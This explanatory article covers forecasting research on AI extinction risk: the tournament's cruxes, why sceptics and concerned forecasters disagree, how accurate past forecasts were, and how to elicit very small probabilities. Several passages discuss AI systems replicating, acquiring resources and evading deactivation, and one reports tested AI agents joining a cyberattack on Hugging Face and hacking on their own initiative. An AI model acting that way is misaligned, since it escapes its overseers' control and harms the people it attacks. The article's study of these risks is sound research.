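| Group | Crux | Chance it happens | Risk estimate if it does | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 1.15% |
| Sceptical | Top superforecasters see a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
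| Sceptical | AI changes or heavily influences a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Concerned | At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 2.43% |
| Concerned | Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% |
| Concerned | An evaluator finds that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% | 1.35% |

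Each group's top crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Karger called these trick cruxes. Participants probably thought that if people they trusted changed their minds, something important must have happened, rather than that they would simply copy their peers. But they didn't trust the other side in the same way. The median sceptic would not change their view at all if the alignment researchers became less worried.

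The evaluator crux had a high value for the concerned group even though their median would stay at 25% if it happened, because some of them would be more worried that dangerous AI had arrived early, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time. Several popular topics, including faster US economic growth and a law requiring AI systems to be tested before release, had no value for the median person on either side.

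The evaluator crux was also the best at bringing the two sides together. To measure this, FRI compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. The middle pair on this crux were Blake (an alias), a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if the evaluator found the dangerous abilities and fall to 19.4% if not. Blake's would stay at about 0.2% either way, so their gap of 22.7 points would grow to 30.3 in the first case and shrink to 19.2 in the second.

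Blake gave the crux a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. FRI combined these into 22.2%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, probably because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then convert it.

The reduction is small because nobody can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. By Yael's own probabilities, the possible rise and fall cancel out. The expected gap shrinks only because the combined chance of 22.2% is 9.3 points lower than Yael's 31.5%. Yael's estimate differs by 11.1 points depending on the answer, so the gap shrinks by 9.3% of 11.1, or about one point. To close much more of the gap, a crux would have to change a concerned person's estimate a lot, and the two sides would have to disagree strongly about whether the crux will happen.

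Several cruxes together might change people's minds more than any single one. A finding that raises a sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1% multiplies their odds by about ten. A second finding, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise it to about 9%. But if the first finding already made the second likely, the second would add little. FRI couldn't ask about every combination, since 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible sets of answers. Karger therefore accepts that events by 2030 could change minds far more than the scores for single cruxes suggest.

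People may also be bad at predicting how events will change their forecasts. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to theirs, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of political attention to AI. Another crux was whether AI would cause two disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate of 25%.

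### Different expectations for the long run

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

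Sceptics attributed the 400-year difference partly to the tasks AI would still be unable to do. They compared these to the rare situations that had held back self-driving cars, and expected physical skills to take longer than mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of cost or a collective decision. The concerned group put the chance at 4%.

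FRI then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making people so miserable that they rated their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the sceptics 30%. Rodriguez concluded that the sceptics weren't confident things would go well, and mainly thought things would take longer to go badly.

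| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because they show medians. The forecasts support Rodriguez on timing, since the sceptics expected most of the harm after 2100. But the thousand-year question changed both the deadline and the outcomes, and the forecasts for 2100 make it possible to separate the two effects.

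With the deadline kept at 2100, broadening the outcomes to include milder disasters raises the concerned group's final estimate from 20% to 35% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 7.6%. The ratio between the estimates falls from about 170 to less than 5, and extending the deadline to 3023 lowers it to 1.3. Most of the narrowing in the ratio therefore comes from broadening the outcomes. But that change widens the gap in percentage points from 20 to 27, and the longer deadline then cuts it to 10.

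Rodriguez's reading therefore fits bad outcomes in general but goes too far for extinction. The sceptics' 30% includes misery and partial population loss, so it doesn't measure how likely they thought extinction was in later centuries. The XPT's follow-up survey is better evidence on that. Superforecasters thought that if AGI arrived by 2070, extinction was three times as likely by 2200 as by 2100, so some of them did expect it later. Still, the sceptics in the 2023 study thought it more likely than not that none of the bad outcomes would happen within a thousand years. Apart from timing, many of them also doubted that AI systems would develop goals that required killing people.

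The concerned group thought people would probably be doing very well by 2100 if powerful AI was in use and hadn't killed everyone. The sceptics expected wellbeing to be lower in that case.

### Different worldviews

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species hundreds of thousands of years old, and the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something much smarter.

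Their starting points also affected their estimates, because the result of multiplying probabilities depends on which outcome someone treats as the default. Many sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, each with an even chance, extinction has a probability of about 3%. Some concerned participants instead listed the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and with the same numbers, survival has a probability of about 3%.

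In the earlier XPT, people who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about nuclear war and engineered diseases, which hinted at a difference that went beyond AI. Rodriguez wondered whether the forecasts partly reflected optimistic or pessimistic temperaments. Karger thought they might, but gave two other explanations. Some people may believe that the world is fragile and that governments handle crises badly, which would raise their estimates of every risk. Or they may expect AI to make biological and nuclear disasters more likely, which would raise all three estimates. He said the XPT's data could not distinguish pessimism from a belief that the risks are linked. He would like to ask both sides how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If the people worried about AI think it came closer than the sceptics do, the two sides probably disagree about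 more than AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doubted that this was a difference in worldview. One said it would be one only if the concerned group reasoned this way about other subjects too, since otherwise it might be special pleading for a belief they were attached to. Another thought it came from the position they were defending, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why the past is a bad guide, while a sceptic can point to the lack of any precedent for AI causing human extinction.

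A third commenter accepted that explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This commenter also saw the argument's failure to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record as a strong warning sign. That is a fair point, but their record comes mostly from questions settled within a year or two, where assuming slow change usually works, so it isn't evidence of how well the same assumption would work if AI caused a sudden break.

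The evidence for different worldviews is the least exact of the four. It comes mainly from reading what participants wrote, and FRI did not test whether they also disagreed about subjects other than AI.

### Where the cruxes stood in late 2026

The cruxes resolve by 2030, and the event in at least one of them appears to have happened already. FRI asked whether AI would be responsible for solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. Understanding AI (November 2026), in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", reported that Levent Alpöge had proved it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Under FRI's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides whether the key pieces of a solution came from AI.

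In 2023, the sceptics had given this crux a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Neither side expected one of the most famous results in mathematics to change their estimates of the risk much, so it should barely affect their disagreement. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't.

The evaluator crux matters more, and events have come closer to meeting it. METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing had joined the attack on Hugging Face. This doesn't meet the crux by itself, because an evaluator has to conclude that leading models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a test. People may also disagree about the wording, since a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement couldn't tell whether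 evading deactivation meant something fairly easy or something that would take a team of human engineers.

The sceptics had given a 5% chance to another crux, that developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it sought power. The same attack seems to meet part of this crux, because FRI counted hacking on the system's own initiative as an example of seeking power. The developer would also have to try to disable or destroy the system.

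The concerned group's top crux now looks less likely to come true. It requires at least three of five alignment researchers to halve their estimates by 2030, and one of the five, Paul Christiano, was warning publicly about the danger by November 2026. Unless he changes his mind, three of the other four would have to halve theirs.

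## How the forecasts have held up and how far to trust them

In 2024 Rodriguez asked Karger to bet on which group would look more accurate once the XPT's short-run questions resolved. Karger expected "muddled" results, according to Rodriguez and Harris. He thought superforecasters would be more accurate on some questions and experts on others, and that experts might do better on AI, where things were moving fastest. He doubted that the scores would show whose view of the risk was right. FRI had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, and the two groups' median short-run forecasts were much the same.

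One question, on how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by the end of 2024, already seemed to favour the experts. The superforecasters' median forecast was about $35 million and the experts' was about $65 million. Some teams had defended low figures by arguing that costs had stayed around $10 million for years. Karger thought both medians would prove too low, especially the superforecasters'. FRI did not include the outcome in its later summary of the scores.

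### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the scores in September 2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. The table uses figures from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* to show the probability each group had given to the AI results that then occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

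| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability here isn't automatically a bad forecast, since someone who spreads their probability over many possible scores will put little on any one of them. But the experts put two to four times as much on the actual result every time. The four results are far from independent, because language models improved faster than people expected, which would have raised all four scores together. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Given the dependence, the evidence may be little stronger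 than a single ratio of about three.

The experts were also too cautious, and forecasters had made this mistake before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH.

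Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

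Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual participants, including superforecasters, did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

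### Later forecasts of AI progress

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd checked forecasts from the following years against 18 months of progress and found that most were also too low. Some of the forecasts came from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has repeatedly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

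Todd had also answered LEAP's questions, and predicted faster AI progress than most respondents. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

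This is an informal exercise by someone who chose the questions and was one of the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a milder picture. It looks at forecasts from a group that was more worried about AI risk than most people are. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were roughly right on most of several benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Some respondents had assumed that developers would be reluctant to report high scores for fear of scrutiny.

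Todd thinks most forecasters did correctly expect AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### What the errors imply about extinction

Short-run accuracy in the XPT was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk, so even if the superforecasters were wrong about AI progress, they aren't necessarily wrong about extinction. If worried and unworried people make nearly the same short-run forecasts, scoring those forecasts can't show which group is right about long-run risk. Karger compared the problem to standing near the start of a curve that might be flat or exponential, where both look the same.

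The survey that followed the XPT gives a rough idea of how much the errors should matter. Superforecasters who answered it put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. If the benchmark errors convinced one of them that AGI would certainly arrive by then, that person's extinction forecast should rise more than fourfold, to the 1% that was the group's median estimate for that case. It would still be a sixth of the 6% that experts gave on the same assumption. The rest of the gap comes from how dangerous each group thought AGI would be once it existed, and benchmark scores are weak evidence of that.

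Todd's point about the economy is relevant to this disagreement because many sceptics expect society to absorb AI slowly, as it has so far. But people who are concerned about AI risk can accept the same data, because a sudden break could follow years of normal-looking GDP and employment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats it as an open problem whether the methods that improve short-run forecasts can be extended to long-run ones.

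### The newest forecasts

LEAP's panel includes experts such as AI scientists, company leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It asks the same people some questions more than once, so it can show whether their views are changing, which a single tournament cannot.

The first repeated question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May. Among experts who had answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved.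 But about three-quarters of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median year for AI that reliably completes software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. For AGI, which LEAP defines as affordable AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Even these forecasts may be too slow. Both groups expected the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured just over three hours before the survey closed.

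Superforecasters and experts agree about how powerful AI will be, but more superforecasters expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive (about 70%, compared with 57.5% of experts).

The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

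| Deadline | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Forecasters of all outlooks thought faster progress would raise the risk because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

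FRI's post does not give superforecasters' answers to this question, so we can't tell from it whether the XPT's gap between 12% and 2.13% has narrowed. Superforecasters evidently don't give low numbers for every kind of harm from AI, though. In the same post, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, to a much smaller disaster in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

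The 2% and 10% are not directly comparable with the 12% that XPT experts gave in 2022, so the difference is not evidence of a fall. The 12% came from about thirty volunteers who had spent months debating, while LEAP surveys a different and broader set of experts. Both new figures also assume a particular pace of progress, which the earlier one did not. Combining the two new figures into a single estimate would require knowing how likely each pace is.

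An earlier round of LEAP offers figures for those weights, but they aren't reliable enough to calculate a total risk. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, these weights give a total between 4% and 8%. But LEAP had asked the experts what share of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a scenario can be the best match without coming true in detail, and FRI said it would correct this in a later version of its report.

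The critic's second, more fundamental objection was that a forecast of how many panellists will choose a scenario isn't a probability. Someone who is sure that 70% of the panel will choose "moderate" and 30% "rapid" would answer 30% for rapid progress, even though they think there is no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The critic also thought that even the slow scenario described very advanced AI, which left people who expected less without a suitable option.

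The comparison between the table's two columns is more reliable, because the same panel answered for both scenarios. The median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress. If forecasters have been underestimating the pace of AI, as most of the scores suggest, the second column deserves more weight than they would have given it in 2025.

### Asking for very small probabilities

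All of this assumes that people can translate their beliefs into percentages. Karger told Rodriguez that most research on how to ask for forecasts uses questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. The XPT's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are far below that range.

FRI also recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them to estimate the same risks. Their median was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger wondered at first whether FRI had learned anything by asking either group. FRI then showed the same people the probabilities of eight or ten other rare events and asked again. Their median fell to one in 30 million for extinction from AI and one in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

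That is a 600,000-fold drop in the estimate for AI, even though FRI hadn't told anyone anything new about AI. At least one of the two answers can't have expressed a settled belief about the risk, and the second isn't obviously better. When FRI removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may not have known how to use the scale, or may have been trying to say that the risk was as low as the survey allowed.

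A known probability can help someone estimate an unknown one if they know how the two events compare. Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. The lightning figure gives no similar help in estimating the risk of human extinction from AI, because nobody knows whether that risk is higher or lower.

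Reference numbers may have influenced the experts too. A critic noticed that the XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them 5%. The AI experts' first median estimate was 6%. But superforecasters had the same material and started at 0.5%, so the list can't explain most of the gap between the groups, though it could have raised both groups' estimates.

FRI has been trying to find better methods for forecasting low probabilities, one of five topics for further research it named in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. By the time of the interview, an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, a co-author of Karger's, had found that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers about rare events with known frequencies. The experiment had only a few hundred participants so far, and Karger didn't know whether the result would last.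 In September 2025 FRI still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work. Until it finds a method that works, the first digit of a figure like 0.38% means very little, and even the number of zeros is uncertain.

### Whether the choice of number changes the decision

Karger did not tell Rodriguez which group to believe. He said superforecasters have a record of accuracy in ordinary times, but someone who thinks AI is changing the world too fast for that record to apply may prefer the forecasts of people working at the frontier. He preferred to see calculations run with both groups' numbers. In Matt Clancy's study of faster science, the two sets of numbers give different answers.

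Clancy used the XPT's forecasts of engineered pandemics, not those of AI. Faster science improves health and raises incomes, but it also lets people build much deadlier viruses sooner. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, he estimates that once people can build such viruses, the superforecasters' answers imply a one in 625,000 chance of extinction each year, while the experts' answers imply one in 4,375, about 143 times as high.

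He then asks how valuable humanity's long-run future would have to be for the extra danger to outweigh the benefits. His unit is one year of wellbeing for everyone now alive. In his more realistic model of health, a year of science is worth about 0.03 units on the superforecasters' numbers. The expected loss from bringing the dangerous period forward by a year is roughly the annual chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the future. This loss equals the benefit when the future is worth about 0.03 × 625,000, or 19,000 years. With the experts' forecasts, the threshold is only 95 years. Someone who expects civilisation to last a few more centuries at today's level would therefore favour faster science on the superforecasters' numbers and a pause on the experts'.

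Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates, and partly because people worried about AI also gave high numbers for unrelated dangers. The most worried third put the chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third. This difference didn't show up when comparing experts with superforecasters, who agreed almost perfectly on natural extinction. Clancy suspects that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophes, whereas habitual optimists would lose points in forecasting tournaments. That is plausible, but forecasters rarely lose points for dismissing a once-in-a-century disaster when a tournament covers only the next year or two.

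His third reason was limited evidence from track records. In one project, specialists forecast biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates implied 2.75 attacks, but only one occurred. FRI's scores, published after Clancy's study, weaken this argument because experts answering within their own field did about as well as superforecasters.

Even 75% confidence in the superforecasters doesn't justify using their number alone. Clancy allows a 25% chance that the experts are right. He halves it because the dangerous discoveries may already have been made, and halves it again because faster science might also produce defences. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science adds a risk of one in 4,375. Multiplying the two gives a risk of one in 70,000, which is nine times the superforecasters' figure and lowers the break-even point from 19,000 years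 to roughly 2,000. The calculation leaves out the lives that faster science would save if it did produce defences. Clancy accepts that the 6% chance could dominate the decision, but he doesn't trust his model so far outside historical experience. He recommends supporting faster science in most cases and paying separately for work that reduces the risks.

The same check works for AI. If a safety measure is worth adopting whenever the chance of extinction exceeds 0.1%, it is worth adopting at either 0.38% or the experts' 3%, so its supporters don't need to settle which group is right. If a measure is worth adopting only when the risk is at least 1%, it is justified only by the experts' figure, and Karger advises being unsure about it. He would also add uncertainty for the way FRI asked the questions. At one in 30 million, neither measure would be worth adopting.
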